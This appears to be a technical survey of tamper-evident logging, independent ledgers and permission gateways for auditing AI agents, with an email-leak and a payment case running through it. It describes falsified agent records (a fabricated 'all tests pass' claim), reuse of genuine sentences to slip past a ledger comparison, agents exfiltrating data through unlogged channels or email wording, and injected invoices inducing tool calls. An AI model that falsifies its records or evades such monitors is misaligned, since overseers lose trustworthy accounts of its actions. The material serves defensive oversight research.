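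Certificate Transparency uses such trees in public logs of the certificates that identify websites to browsers, so that a site's owner can notice a wrongly issued certificate. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define an inclusion proof like the one above and a consistency proof, which shows that a later log still contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose a log with four entries and root $k$ grows to seven entries. The log supplies one hash, $l$, which covers entries five to seven, and the auditor checks that hashing $k$ with $l$ gives the new root. The hashing rule puts one byte in front of single entries and a different byte in front of pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a hash from inside the tree as an entry.

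Kamimura argues that the two kinds of proof together can show that an audit trail is complete, but this holds only for records that were in the log at an earlier checkpoint. If the harness never wrote an entry for the email, every proof would still succeed.

### What the tamper tests caught

Bindschaedler and colleagues attacked a log of 10,000 synthetic events in four ways. They tried each attack at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the very end. In a fork, someone creates a second log that starts the same as the real one and then diverges.

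| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and outside checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Logs without a chain detected no tampering, and no version raised a false alarm. The chain missed edits and deletions at one position in ten, the last record, because no later record holds its hash. The Merkle tree detected these changes too, because the recorder had already stored the hashes of the finished batch. But the test log's length was a multiple of 100, so its last batch was complete. In a running log, up to 99 recent records belong to a batch that the recorder hasn't sealed yet, and an edit to the last of them, or its deletion, would still go undetected.

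The 90% figure depends on where the edits were made. If they had fallen at random, the chain would have missed about one in 10,000. Neither number is much use for judging a real case, since someone who wants to hide the agent's latest action will edit the record of that action, which is the one the chain doesn't protect.

The bottom row matters most for a dispute with an operator. In the tests of edits and deletions, the tamperer changed a record without updating the surrounding hashes. A competent operator would recompute them, producing a fork in which all the hashes are consistent. The chain and the tree detected none of the ten forks, but comparing the roots with those deposited earlier detected all of them.

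That last result follows almost by definition, because different records give a different root. Depositing the roots with a notary would have produced the same result. The test therefore supports outside checkpoints in general and doesn't favour the blockchain that Bindschaedler and colleagues used.

### Overhead and price

The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. These figures are totals, although Bindschaedler and colleagues describe them as what the system adds. It used about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than the plain JSON log, and most of the extra time went on the hash chain. Every hundredth event took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder also had to build the tree and sign the transaction that carries the checkpoint. These timings leave out the network, which the recorder can use in the background. Even the slow events hardly matter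 to an agent, since model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds.

Signing once per batch reduces computation. Crosby and Wallach's prototype, which signed after every event, handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

The price of the checkpoints is a projection. Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 of them to Base Sepolia, a test version of a network that runs on top of the Ethereum blockchain and charges much lower fees. A checkpoint used 91,800 units of gas on average, gas being the measure of computation that Ethereum charges for. They then assumed a price of 0.01 gwei per unit, where a gwei is a billionth of an ether, and $2,500 per ether. One checkpoint would then cost

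$$91{,}800 \times 0.01 \times 10^{-9} \times 2{,}500 \approx 0.0023 \text{ dollars}.$$

Sealing 100,000 events in epochs of 100 takes 1,000 checkpoints, which cost about $2.30 in total. If the gas price were ten times higher, they would cost $23. On Ethereum's main network, at an assumed 30 gwei per unit of gas, they would cost $6,885.

The operator can pay less by making the epochs longer, but records stay unprotected until the next checkpoint. Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed one event per second, so a 100-event epoch would close in 100 seconds. Many agents are far less busy. If the firm's email agent produced 20 events a day, an epoch would take five days to fill. The recipient's complaint would arrive the next day, when the firm could still rewrite the record without contradicting any checkpoint. Closing each epoch after an hour at most would solve this and, at the assumed prices,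 cost about six cents a day.

The agent keeps working when the blockchain is unavailable, so an operator can also withhold a checkpoint and blame an outage. An outside party has to watch for missing checkpoints.

### Whom to trust with a checkpoint

The places to deposit a checkpoint differ mainly in whom the auditor has to trust.

| Place of deposit | Whom or what the auditor must trust | Main weakness |
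| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed root that the operator keeps | The operator | The operator can sign a second version |
| Signed root sent to a business partner | The partner, to have kept it | Of little use to people outside the relationship |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | The log can show different people different versions |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's key and clock | The operator can have two versions stamped and show one |
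| Public blockchain | The network, to stay available and not reverse old entries | The auditor must know which account is the operator's |

A timestamping authority receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. Racioppi (2026) plans to seal checkpoints this way in *Mandato*, a proxy for checking agents' tool calls against signed permissions. The first version would use ordinary timestamps. Later versions would use qualified timestamps, which have a presumption of integrity in EU member states under eIDAS, the law on electronic signatures and related services. Racioppi is still building the system and reports no measurements.

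Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. They say a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain for parties that have already agreed on an auditor. They argue for a blockchain when two organisations are in a dispute and have not agreed on a neutral third party, because anyone can read the chain and the checkpoint survives even if the operator goes out of business. They didn't build or measure any of the alternatives, and they rate the blockchain as the most expensive option per event in their own comparison.

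Their argument seems too strong for two firms that already work together. The firms' agents exchange messages anyway, and each message can carry the sender's latest signed root. Neither firm has to pay a fee or choose an intermediary. Schneier and Kelsey similarly proposed cross-linking the logs of different machines. If one firm later produces a rewritten log, the other has the first firm's signature on the old root.

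The customer whose data leaked has no such arrangement with the firm. In the EU, though, a qualified timestamp could help the customer too, because the law recognizes it even without an agreement between the two sides.

Using a blockchain also takes some preparation before the dispute. The auditor must know which contract and which account belong to the firm's recorder, and Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the operator publish these separately, for example in a signed statement. If the firm publishes them only after the complaint, it could have kept two accounts with different histories and now name the more convenient one. The auditor still needs the record, the proof and perhaps a decryption key, which someone has to maintain in ordinary storage.

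The blockchain does have one clear advantage over timestamps. A timestamping authority returns its stamp to the firm, which can have two versions of an epoch stamped and later hide one. On a blockchain, everyone can see if the same published account posts two roots for the same epoch. Under the rules of the Flight Recorder, the earlier root counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. But to exploit the weakness of timestamps, the firm would have to prepare a false version of the email's record within the hour, before anyone had complained.

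A transparency log offers similar visibility if it shows everyone the same list. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can show different views to different people, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors compare the roots they receive, or that the logger publish its roots somewhere public, such as a newspaper. Kamimura proposes depositing the log's roots elsewhere, perhaps hourly or daily, in case the log's operator colludes with the firm.

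For the email agent, hourly timestamps and signed roots sent to regular partners would probably be enough. A blockchain makes more sense for agents that deal with strangers in many countries, because no single authority has legal standing in all of them. Using one costs a few dollars per 100,000 events, so price is not a strong reason to avoid it.

### Who holds the signing key

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly these bytes, but not when they signed or whether they had signed something else before.

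Suppose the firm holds the signing key and has deposited no root with an outside party. It removes customers.csv from the email's record, recomputes the later hashes and roots, and signs the new roots. An auditor who checks the log will find that every hash matches and every signature is valid. If the firm had deposited the original root with an outside party, the new root would not match it, even though the firm holds the key.

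The firm's signature is still useful as evidence against the firm. If the firm once gave a partner a signed entry showing the attachment, it can't plausibly deny producing that entry. An intruder who steals the key can also sign false entries in the firm's name, which is a reason to keep the key away from the machine that runs the agent, for example in dedicated hardware.

Kodathala's gateway authenticates users' messages with a code called an HMAC. The same secret key both produces and checks the code, and the gateway holds a copy of every user's key. If M. Lind approved the email with such a code, the gateway could verify that the approval came from someone with her key. But the customer's lawyer could object that the firm's gateway could have produced the same code. Kodathala accepts that these codes don't give third parties the proof that a digital signature would.

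A digital signature would be much stronger evidence if only Lind held the secret key, and it would stay valid even if the firm rewrote the rest of the log. If the firm's IT department issued the key and kept a copy, the customer would again have to trust the firm. No signature can show that Lind read the prompt before approving it.

When a timestamping authority signs a root, it vouches only that the hash existed at a certain time. It hasn't seen the log and knows nothing about the email. Signatures also weaken over time, so for records that must remain verifiable for decades, Kamimura advises considering signature algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

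### Showing one entry and withholding the rest

An auditor who investigates the email shouldn't have to read everything else that the agent did. The Flight Recorder can encrypt each payload under its own key. It starts from a master secret and uses HKDF, a standard one-way method for deriving keys, to produce a key $K_t$ for each epoch and a key $k_{t,i}$ for each event:

$$K_t = \mathrm{HKDF}(\text{master}, \text{epoch } t), \qquad k_{t,i} = \mathrm{HKDF}(K_t, \text{event } i).$$

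The firm gives the auditor only the key for the email's payload. The auditor decrypts the payload, hashes it, compares the result with the hash in the event record, and follows the inclusion proof to the checkpoint. The auditor can't use this key to derive the keys for other events. Anyone with the epoch key $K_t$, such as a court that ordered the firm to hand it over, could read the whole epoch, so Bindschaedler and colleagues limit their claim to audits in which the operator cooperates.

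The older design by Schneier and Kelsey also uses a separate key for each entry, and it controls which types of entry each reader can see. The trusted machine derives each key partly from the entry's type. If a reader who is allowed to see only network errors requests a payroll entry by labeling it a network error, the machine returns a key that doesn't work.

Selective disclosure lets the firm choose what to show, so the auditor needs a way to find out what it withholds. The event records help because they leave the tool's name and the time readable. An auditor can count the emails the agent sent on a given morning and ask for the keys to all of them. The readable fields also reveal something about the firm's business to anyone who holds the records.

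Crosby and Wallach offer a stronger check, in which the recorder marks records of a certain kind, such as emails with attachments. Each hash in the tree carries the mark too if any record below it does. When the auditor asks for all emails with attachments, the firm returns the marked records and just the top hash of each unmarked branch. The tree's hashes cover the marks, so the firm can't leave out a marked record without breaking the proof. The check depends on the recorder marking records correctly, and the operator has to decide what to mark before the log begins.

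### Deleting personal data from a log that nobody may change

Firms usually keep personal data outside the chain so that they can meet their legal duty to erase it when a customer asks, without breaking the chain. The event record holds only a hash of the payload, so the firm can make the payload unreadable while every hash, proof and checkpoint stays valid. Kodathala's gateway clears the encrypted payload from old rows, marks the rows as redacted and adds the redaction to the log. Destroying the encryption key also makes any copies left in backups unreadable.

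The Flight Recorder's chain of derived keys makes this harder. Deleting the key for one event achieves nothing, because anyone with the epoch key can derive it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy or replace the epoch key. By the same reasoning, that isn't enough if the operator keeps the master secret, because anyone with that secret can derive the epoch key again. Destroying the epoch key would also make the other 99 payloads unreadable unless the operator first re-encrypted them under a new key.

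An operator who expects erasure requests could instead give each event its own random key and store the keys separately. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 100,000 events would take about 3.2 megabytes. The operator could then destroy a single event's key, but would have to protect and back up a large set of keys and delete the destroyed key from the backups too.

The remaining hash can still reveal information about the payload. If a payload contained only a recipient's address, anyone with the event record could hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the payload before hashing prevents this, if the operator destroys that value along with the rest of the payload. The record also keeps the time and the tool's name, which might identify the customer when combined with other data. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies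 the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, on how easily someone could link the remaining metadata to a person, and on how long the operator keeps that metadata.

Erasure also destroys evidence, because once the firm deletes the email's payload, no one can tell from the log alone what the agent sent.

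## Records that leave things out, and how a second writer exposes them

When the firm erases an email's payload, the event record and its hash stay in the log, so an auditor can still see that the entry once had content. If the harness never logged the email, the auditor sees no sign that anything is missing. Such a log has integrity, because nobody has changed its entries, but it lacks completeness, which requires an entry for every relevant event.

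Financial auditors test the two properties separately. To check whether a company's books are complete, they start from an outside source, such as a third party's confirmation, and look for the matching entry. Zhao and colleagues point out that by default there is no outside source to check an agent's log against, because nothing else records each action.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao and colleagues turn this observation into a proof about auditable claims. Each auditable claim has a decision rule that takes the records as input and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

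The proof assumes that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own log and may sign it. This party may leave out actions but never records one it didn't take. The proof also assumes that independent writers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter their records.

Suppose the claim is that a person approved every email the agent sent in March. In one possible history, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with approval. In another, it also sent email *c* without approval and left it out of its log. The log contains *a* and *b* in both cases. If $R(h)$ stands for the records that the auditor reads in history $h$, and $d$ for the decision rule, then

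$$R(h_1) = R(h_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R(h_1)) = d(R(h_2)).$$

The rule has to return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

Suppose that, whatever happened in March, the agent could have sent one more unapproved email without changing any independent record. Then for every history in which the claim is true, there is another history with the same records in which the claim is false. A sound rule can therefore never return "supported", however many entries the log contains.

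Signing the log doesn't change this. In both histories, the team signs the entries for *a* and *b*, links them in a hash chain and deposits the same root with an outside party. The signatures, chain and root all verify whether or not the agent sent *c*.

How much this argument matters depends on whether the agent could act without leaving an independent record. If every email must pass through a gateway, sending *c* leaves an entry there, and the two histories no longer look the same. The gateway makes "supported" possible for claims about email, but not for claims about files or payments.

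A sound rule also has to be right every time, which is a stricter standard than most audits use. Zhao and colleagues leave sampling aside, but an auditor who accepts some risk could use it. If the gateway's log holds 10,000 emails and the auditor finds approvals for all of a random 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the emails lack approval. A sample from the agent's own log would give no such assurance about *c*, because *c* isn't in that log.

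### Why refuting a claim takes less evidence

For the same reason, a single violation contradicts a claim about every email. If the gateway shows that the agent sent *c*, and a complete list of approvals contains no approval for it, every history that fits these records includes an unapproved email. To support the claim, the auditor would need to rule out a violation in every email the agent sent.

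How easily an auditor can refute a claim of compliance depends on the policy. If the policy forbids emails to a certain address, a single gateway entry with that address refutes the claim. If the policy requires approval, the violation is a missing approval, so the auditor must show that the list of approvals is complete, but only for the period in which someone could have approved that email.

An approval that appears only in the agent's own log can't support the claim either, because the agent could have written the same log if nobody had approved anything. Zhao and colleagues extend this to approvals that omit a detail the policy requires. If the independent record shows that M. Lind approved an email but doesn't show which attachment it had, it can't establish whether she approved the customer file.

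### The email case in five states

Zhao and colleagues apply these rules to their claim that every external email with an attachment met the firm's approval policy in March. They constructed the records for teaching, without running an agent. The policy requires each approval to be a grant, which is a permission that an authorization server issues for stated actions.

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
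| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The agent's configuration, with an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | Matching entries for one email in the agent's, server's and gateway's logs | This email met the policy, but the March claim remains open |
| C | A confirmation in the agent's chat interface and a delivery at the gateway, but no grant in a complete server log | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
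| D | An agent entry that names no grant, and a gap in the server's log | This email is undecidable |
| E | Three emails in the agent's signed log and four at the gateway | The fourth email is undecidable |

States A and D remain unresolved because a configuration doesn't show what the agent sent, and the missing part of the server's log may have included the approval. In state B, the finding for this email doesn't depend only on the agent's account, because the server recorded the approval four seconds before the gateway logged the delivery, and both recorded the same recipient and attachment.

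None of the five states yields "supported" for the March claim. For that, the auditor would need a complete gateway log for March and a valid grant for every delivery in it.

State C applies even though somebody apparently clicked a button to confirm the email, because the policy requires a grant on the server and the agent's interface wrote that confirmation. Zhao and colleagues add that the verdict shows only that the required grant didn't exist, not that the user didn't intend to send the email.

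The verdict in state C also assumes that the agent's log contains no invented actions. The gateway proves that someone sent the email, and the agent's own entry identifies the agent as the sender. A firm has little reason to invent a violation by its own agent, so the assumption is usually safe. It is less safe if the harness is faulty or an intruder controls it.

State E is the clearest example of integrity without completeness. The agent's log passes every cryptographic check, but it lists three emails and the gateway's log lists four. An auditor with only the agent's log wouldn't know that one was missing. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that the harness doesn't log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway also recorded which program sent each message, the auditor could tell whether the agent was responsible.

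### What existing harnesses leave out

The firm in this case has two useful outside records, but most agent software comes with none. In the *Hearsay* benchmark, Dai and colleagues used language models to read the source code of sixteen frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and SWE-agent. None kept a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check against something the framework hadn't written. Three kept an audit log that was useful only to someone who trusted the framework.

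They also graded each framework's session record. Fourteen frameworks either kept no durable record or kept one that the software rewrites or deletes in normal use. Two kept records that the software only adds to. None had a second writer, meaning a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events. A model from another vendor repeated the main assessment and also found no framework that qualified. The sample excludes products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

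The researchers then modified a harness, the open-source coding tool aider, to falsify its record, and ran it 28 times. In 14 runs, it left the model's first reply out of the record. In the other 14, it added a paragraph in which the agent claimed to have rerun all the tests and seen them pass. The hash chain over the harness's record verified on all 28 runs, as the proof predicts, because the harness computed the hashes from whatever it wrote.

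A harness's record can be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with the harness. In 28 ordinary runs of SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, the model made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them were missing from the saved record. At least one call was missing in 19 of the 28 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 occurred when the model sent several calls at once, which SWE-agent rejects. Another 14 included an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and two remained unexplained.

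Rejected calls probably did no damage outside the agent, so these gaps are less alarming than their number makes them seem. A gap would still matter in the email case, where the agent may have tried to send a different version first. SWE-agent reported each rejection to the model, so the model was also responding to events missing from the record.

Dai and colleagues checked 365 unaltered records from five harnesses for missing or mislabelled model output. They found 33 records that could mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from one harness, SWE-agent.

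### How well readers spot a false record

A careful reader might notice that something is wrong with a record even without a second record to compare it with. To test this, Dai and colleagues made altered copies of 115 records by removing, changing or adding a message. They refined the alterations until a model shown both copies side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Three models and a panel of people then judged one copy at a time.

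| Reader | Altered copies noticed | Clean copies wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.2% | 41.7% |
| Human panel | 36.5% | 9.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best reader. It detected about half of the alterations and rarely raised a false alarm. Gemini detected more, but mostly because it flagged so many records. About ten percentage points of its false-alarm rate came from placeholders the researchers had inserted to shorten the records. If one record in ten were altered, about half of Claude's warnings would be correct, compared with less than a fifth of Gemini's.

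Omissions were harder to notice than additions. Claude caught 39% of the omissions and 66% of the fabricated messages, while DeepSeek caught 22% of the omissions and 80% of the fabricated messages. The runs in which aider's record was false show the same difference. When asked directly whether each record was faithful, Claude rejected all 14 with the invented paragraph. It rejected seven of the 14 with the missing reply, but also five of 13 faithful records, so it did little better than guessing at detecting missing replies.

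A record can be good enough for finding a bug and still be poor evidence in a dispute. From the records of 140 runs, the three models correctly named the fault in the code in 74% to 91% of cases, but they overestimated how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own statements. Claude described 87% of the passages it cited as corroborated, while under the researchers' fixed rules, 69% were. The figures for Gemini were 96% and 41%.

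### Comparing two accounts

Dai and colleagues put their second writer at two points that a harness can't avoid: its traffic with the model and its actions on the machine. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and reply. A monitor logs every process that starts, its exit code, and every file that changes. These entries form a ledger, which the researchers keep out of the harness's reach and protect with a hash chain and outside timestamps.

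A program then divides both accounts into units. A unit is one message from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output. If $W$ is the set of units in the ledger and $R$ the set in the harness's record, then

$$\text{omitted} = W \setminus R, \qquad \text{fabricated} = R \setminus W.$$

Suppose the ledger contains "run the tests", "2 tests failed" and "the fix is incomplete", while the record contains "run the tests", "2 tests failed" and "all tests pass". The harness omitted "the fix is incomplete", which appears only in the ledger, and made up "all tests pass", which appears only in the record. Together, these differences suggest that the harness replaced one message with the other.

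Records must be compared with the ledger in both directions. In an early test on the main runs, the researchers compared SWE-agent's records only from the ledger to the record and detected five of 20 alterations. For the other four harnesses, they compared in both directions and detected 93 of 95. Some of SWE-agent's misses had another cause. Its files sometimes keep a second copy of a message, which can survive when someone deletes the first.

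The program also needs exemptions, because a harness legitimately adds some text. For example, it may record a final tool output that it never sends back to the model. The researchers exempt units based on their position in the file, never their wording, because an attacker could copy exempt wording into a false message.

Giving the ledger to a model reader was no substitute for this comparison. On the main runs, how often the readers named the fault changed by two points or less when they had the ledger. Dai and colleagues didn't test whether the ledger made readers better at finding alterations.

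### How often the comparison works

An auditor usually has only one copy of a record, so the useful tests are those in which the program checked each record in isolation.

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records held out when the researchers wrote most of the rules | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| New runs with GPT-5.5, under rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
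| Two more harnesses, under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

On the held-out records, the comparison found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewritten messages and 38 of 43 fabrications. It raised only one false alarm, but the researchers had added some exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named earlier, the program flagged 37 clean records, most of which involved a harmless final output. A firm that applies this method to a new harness should expect similar false alarms until it gets the exemptions right.

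The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption beforehand. In three harnesses, the comparison found 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewrites and all 19 fabrications. It reported no fabrications in the 84 clean records. The omission check flagged 15 of those records, all from SWE-agent, but in each case the harness had in fact dropped a tool call.

The program raised no false alarms in 84 runs. If the runs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.5%, but they were not fully independent because they repeated the same fourteen tasks. To check that the rules weren't too lax, the researchers compared 199 clean records with ledgers from runs of different tasks, and the program flagged every one.

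The overhead seems modest. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger took 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every version. They calculate that 1.08 times would be enough. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than storage, because the ledger duplicates everything the harness sends to the model. Keeping only the fields that a decision rule needs would expose less data, but the program could then no longer compare whole messages.

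### Attempts to defeat the comparison

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one fabrication to each of 100 records without being detected, over two rounds. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from the same run, and all got past the original check. For example, a harness could copy "all tests pass" from an early stage of a run to the end, after the agent had broken something.

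The check has this weakness because it uses sets, which don't record how often a unit occurs, so one genuine sentence can account for any number of copies. After the first round, the researchers repaired a stricter version of the check in which each ledger entry can account for only one unit. The attacker knew about this repair in the second round, but the stricter version still caught all 50 attempts. It also flagged two of 21 clean records from the cline harness, where the original check had flagged none.

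A harness can also send the same false output to both the model and the record. In 14 runs, the researchers modified a harness to replace a failing test's output with passing output before the model received it. The proxy received the same false output, so the two accounts of the conversation agreed. A test failed in 11 of the runs, and in all 11 the monitor on the machine logged an exit code that showed the failure. The monitor raised no alarm in 14 other runs in which the harness did not falsify output. The second writer therefore has to record what happened on the machine as well as what the harness sent to the model.

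Even so, an exit code shows only whether a process reported success, not the text it produced. If the harness changes the last tool output of a run and never sends it to the model, the ledger has no copy of the original. The program missed one rewrite in the GPT-5.5 runs for this reason.

The comparison also doesn't cover the prompts that a harness writes, including text attributed to a user, because no second writer observes where they come from. One of the five fabrications that the program missed in the held-out records was in a user prompt. This gap is serious for the email agent, because the comparison wouldn't reveal whether the harness had fabricated a message in which M. Lind approved the attachment. The auditor would need an approval that Lind had given through a separate server.

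These results all come from five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, in a sandbox run by one research team, which also designed most of the alterations. An agent that works for days and uses many outside services would have more channels to cover.

### Numbering the entries

Numbering the entries can also reveal a missing one without a full second copy. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for systems in which several agents work together. The design puts recorders outside the agents at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers the entries in a channel consecutively, links them with hashes, and regularly publishes a root.

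If entries 41, 42 and 44 reach the log, an auditor knows that 43 is missing. A program can flag the gap as soon as 44 arrives, while the system is still running. The gap doesn't show what entry 43 contained, whereas a ledger with full messages would. But the auditor can detect the gap from one log, without matching messages between two formats.

The numbers are useful only if the party that leaves entries out doesn't also assign them. A harness that numbers its own log can skip email *c* and give the next email the number *c* would have had. In the proposal, the recorders assign the numbers and keep their signing keys in protected hardware, where the agents can't reach them. Omitting the last entry also leaves no gap. If someone suppresses entry 44 and the agent does nothing more, the log ends at 43. Regular entries stating that nothing has happened would limit how long such an omission could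 go unnoticed.

Sardianos and colleagues also want the operator to publish a signed list of the channels it records and those it knows it doesn't record, before the system starts. If the auditor found no record of a change to the agent's memory, the list would show whether the operator had never arranged to record such changes or a promised record had disappeared. The verdict would be "undecidable" either way, but only a missing promised record would suggest that the operator broke a commitment.

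The proposal describes an architecture that its designers haven't built. They leave open whether recording at all five points is practical in a busy system. The short delay that Dai and colleagues measured is encouraging, but they measured it only for model calls.

### What still escapes

A second writer can't record an action that never reaches it. Sardianos and colleagues say their guarantee holds only for the channels that the recorders cover. Suppose the email agent can also browse the web and enters the customer's data into an online form. The mail gateway has no entry for this, no number is missing, and the agent's email log matches the gateway's. An auditor who concluded from the matching logs that no data left the firm would be wrong.

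The operator can reduce this risk by closing the other routes. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 valid runs. A coding agent can work under that restriction. An agent that sends emails and queries outside services needs more exits, and the operator has to put a recorder at each one. Even then, an agent could hide information in the wording of an ordinary email. The log would contain the complete message, but its readers might not recognise what it conveyed.

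The writers may also work together. In the constructed email case, the agent's team, the identity team and the IT department supply the three logs. They may be independent enough for an internal audit, but to a customer in dispute with the firm, all three belong to the opposing side. A manager with authority over all of them could have the same email removed from each log.

Dai and colleagues face the same problem, because they assume that the operator who runs the ledger is honest. They looked for a copy that the operator couldn't change and found one at the model provider. The provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs matched the ledger byte for byte, and the comparison produced the same findings from either source. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The copies also cover only the conversation with the model,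 so they can't show which emails left the firm.

An outside witness to the effect itself, such as the recipient's mail server, would be more useful here. Sardianos and colleagues hold that nobody can defeat a dishonest recorder within a single trust domain, meaning a part of the system that one party controls. They argue that an auditor can expose the recorder's dishonesty only when its records conflict with those from another domain, so they would require independent witnesses in separate domains before a finding may name a responsible party.

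If every organisation that recorded the email agrees to omit it, they are in effect one audited party, and the argument about emails *a*, *b* and *c* applies to their combined logs. No rule applied only to those logs can determine whether the agent sent the email. The recipient's own copy would be the only evidence that it did.

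## Refusing actions that lack a recorded permission

A mail gateway that keeps its own log can reveal an email missing from the agent's record, but only after the email is sent. The same gateway could refuse to deliver any email that lacks a recorded permission. In this design, a gateway outside the model checks each proposed action and records its decision before any permitted action runs.

### One payment, step by step

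Suppose a firm's agent reads a supplier's invoice and proposes to pay €4,200 to Norvik Paper, a hypothetical supplier. The firm lets the agent pay listed suppliers up to €5,000 at a time and €20,000 a month, but a person must confirm each payment.

1. The agent sends the gateway a request with the account number, amount and invoice number. It has no bank credentials of its own.
2. The gateway compares each value with the firm's rules.
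3. The gateway shows the request to someone in the finance department. If she approves, an authorization server issues a grant for exactly this account, amount and invoice. The grant works once and expires after ten minutes.
4. The gateway compares the request with the grant, writes an entry with its decision, and waits until the entry is safely on disk.
5. The gateway sends the payment to the bank with its own credentials.
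6. The gateway adds an entry with the bank's reply.

The gateway logs its decision before paying because it might crash between the two steps. The log would then show a permitted payment with no result, and the firm could ask the bank whether the money had left. If the gateway paid first and crashed before logging the decision, nobody would know to check. The gateway also logs refusals, so an auditor can see what the agent tried to do.

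### Mandato: signed permissions with a trace of every rule

Racioppi's Mandato puts such a gateway into the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call tools. The agent connects to Mandato as if it were the tool, and the real tool accepts connections only from Mandato. The permissions are in a mandate, a file signed by the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. Each clause of a mandate has four parts,

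$$g = (\tau, \Pi, \kappa, q),$$

where $\tau$ is the tool, $\Pi$ the limits on its arguments, $\kappa$ the level of oversight (automatic, confirm or forbid) and $q$ an optional quota. The limits can use only simple tests, such as a fixed list or a numeric range, so that a single line can explain the result of each one. Mandato logs all of these results. The trace for the payment might look like this.

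| Rule | Value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account belongs to a listed supplier | Norvik Paper's account | Passes |
| Amount is at most €5,000 | €4,200 | Passes |
| Monthly total is at most €20,000 | €13,900 + €4,200 = €18,100 | Passes |
| Level of oversight | Confirm | Goes to a person |

A clause is admissible for a call $c$ if the signatures are valid, the mandate is in force, every test passes and the quota isn't used up. Mandato then decides by the rule

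$$\delta(c) = \begin{cases} \text{permit} & \text{if an admissible clause has } \kappa = \text{automatic} \\ \text{escalate} & \text{if not, but one has } \kappa = \text{confirm} \\ \text{deny} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

No model takes part in this decision. As written, the rule checks for automatic clauses first. If one clause forbids payments to a certain supplier and an older clause allows automatic payments to every listed supplier, a payment to that supplier goes through. A firm would have to check its mandates for such overlaps or change the rule to check prohibitions first.

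An agent can pass part of its mandate to another agent, but it can't add tools, loosen the limits or change "confirm" to "automatic". Racioppi lists how quotas should interact with delegation as an open design question. If three agents each received a copy of the €20,000 quota, they could together spend €60,000.

The threat model includes an agent under an attacker's control, which can do no more than the mandate allows. It also includes a principal who later denies giving permission, a claim contradicted by the signature on the mandate. A dishonest operator can still suppress entries before the next outside checkpoint. Misuse that passes every test is out of scope.

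So far, Racioppi has only set targets for Mandato. One is to keep the delay to at most 5% of a tool's median running time in 95% of automatic decisions. Another is to log every call that reaches a tool, even when the proxy restarts or the decision service fails.

### aiAuthZ: keys and policy on another machine

Kodathala's aiAuthZ keeps the policy, users' keys and passwords for outside services on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. If the policy were on the same machine as the agent, an attacker who took over the agent might be able to change it.

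The gateway also checks who is making the request. The authentication code on each user message covers the text, the session, the time and a single-use random number. Every tool call must cite the latest verified message. The gateway then checks the user's role, the arguments and the number of recent calls, and logs its decision before it responds. Text in an invoice, such as "the owner has approved this", does not authorize a call.

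Kodathala assumes that an attacker can put any text in front of the model and can replay old messages, but doesn't have the users' keys or access to the gateway's machine. The identity check is less useful when the attacker works through a genuine request. If an employee asks the agent to pay this month's invoices and one of them is fake, the agent pays it with the employee's authority. Only a limit on the arguments, such as a list of known accounts, can stop that payment.

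Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios, each designed to induce a dangerous tool call. The 14 models that completed all eight varied in how often they attempted the call, from no scenarios to five. The gateway blocked every attempt, which Kodathala acknowledges was guaranteed because the policy denied those tools to anyone but the owner. The test does show that the blocking doesn't depend on the model.

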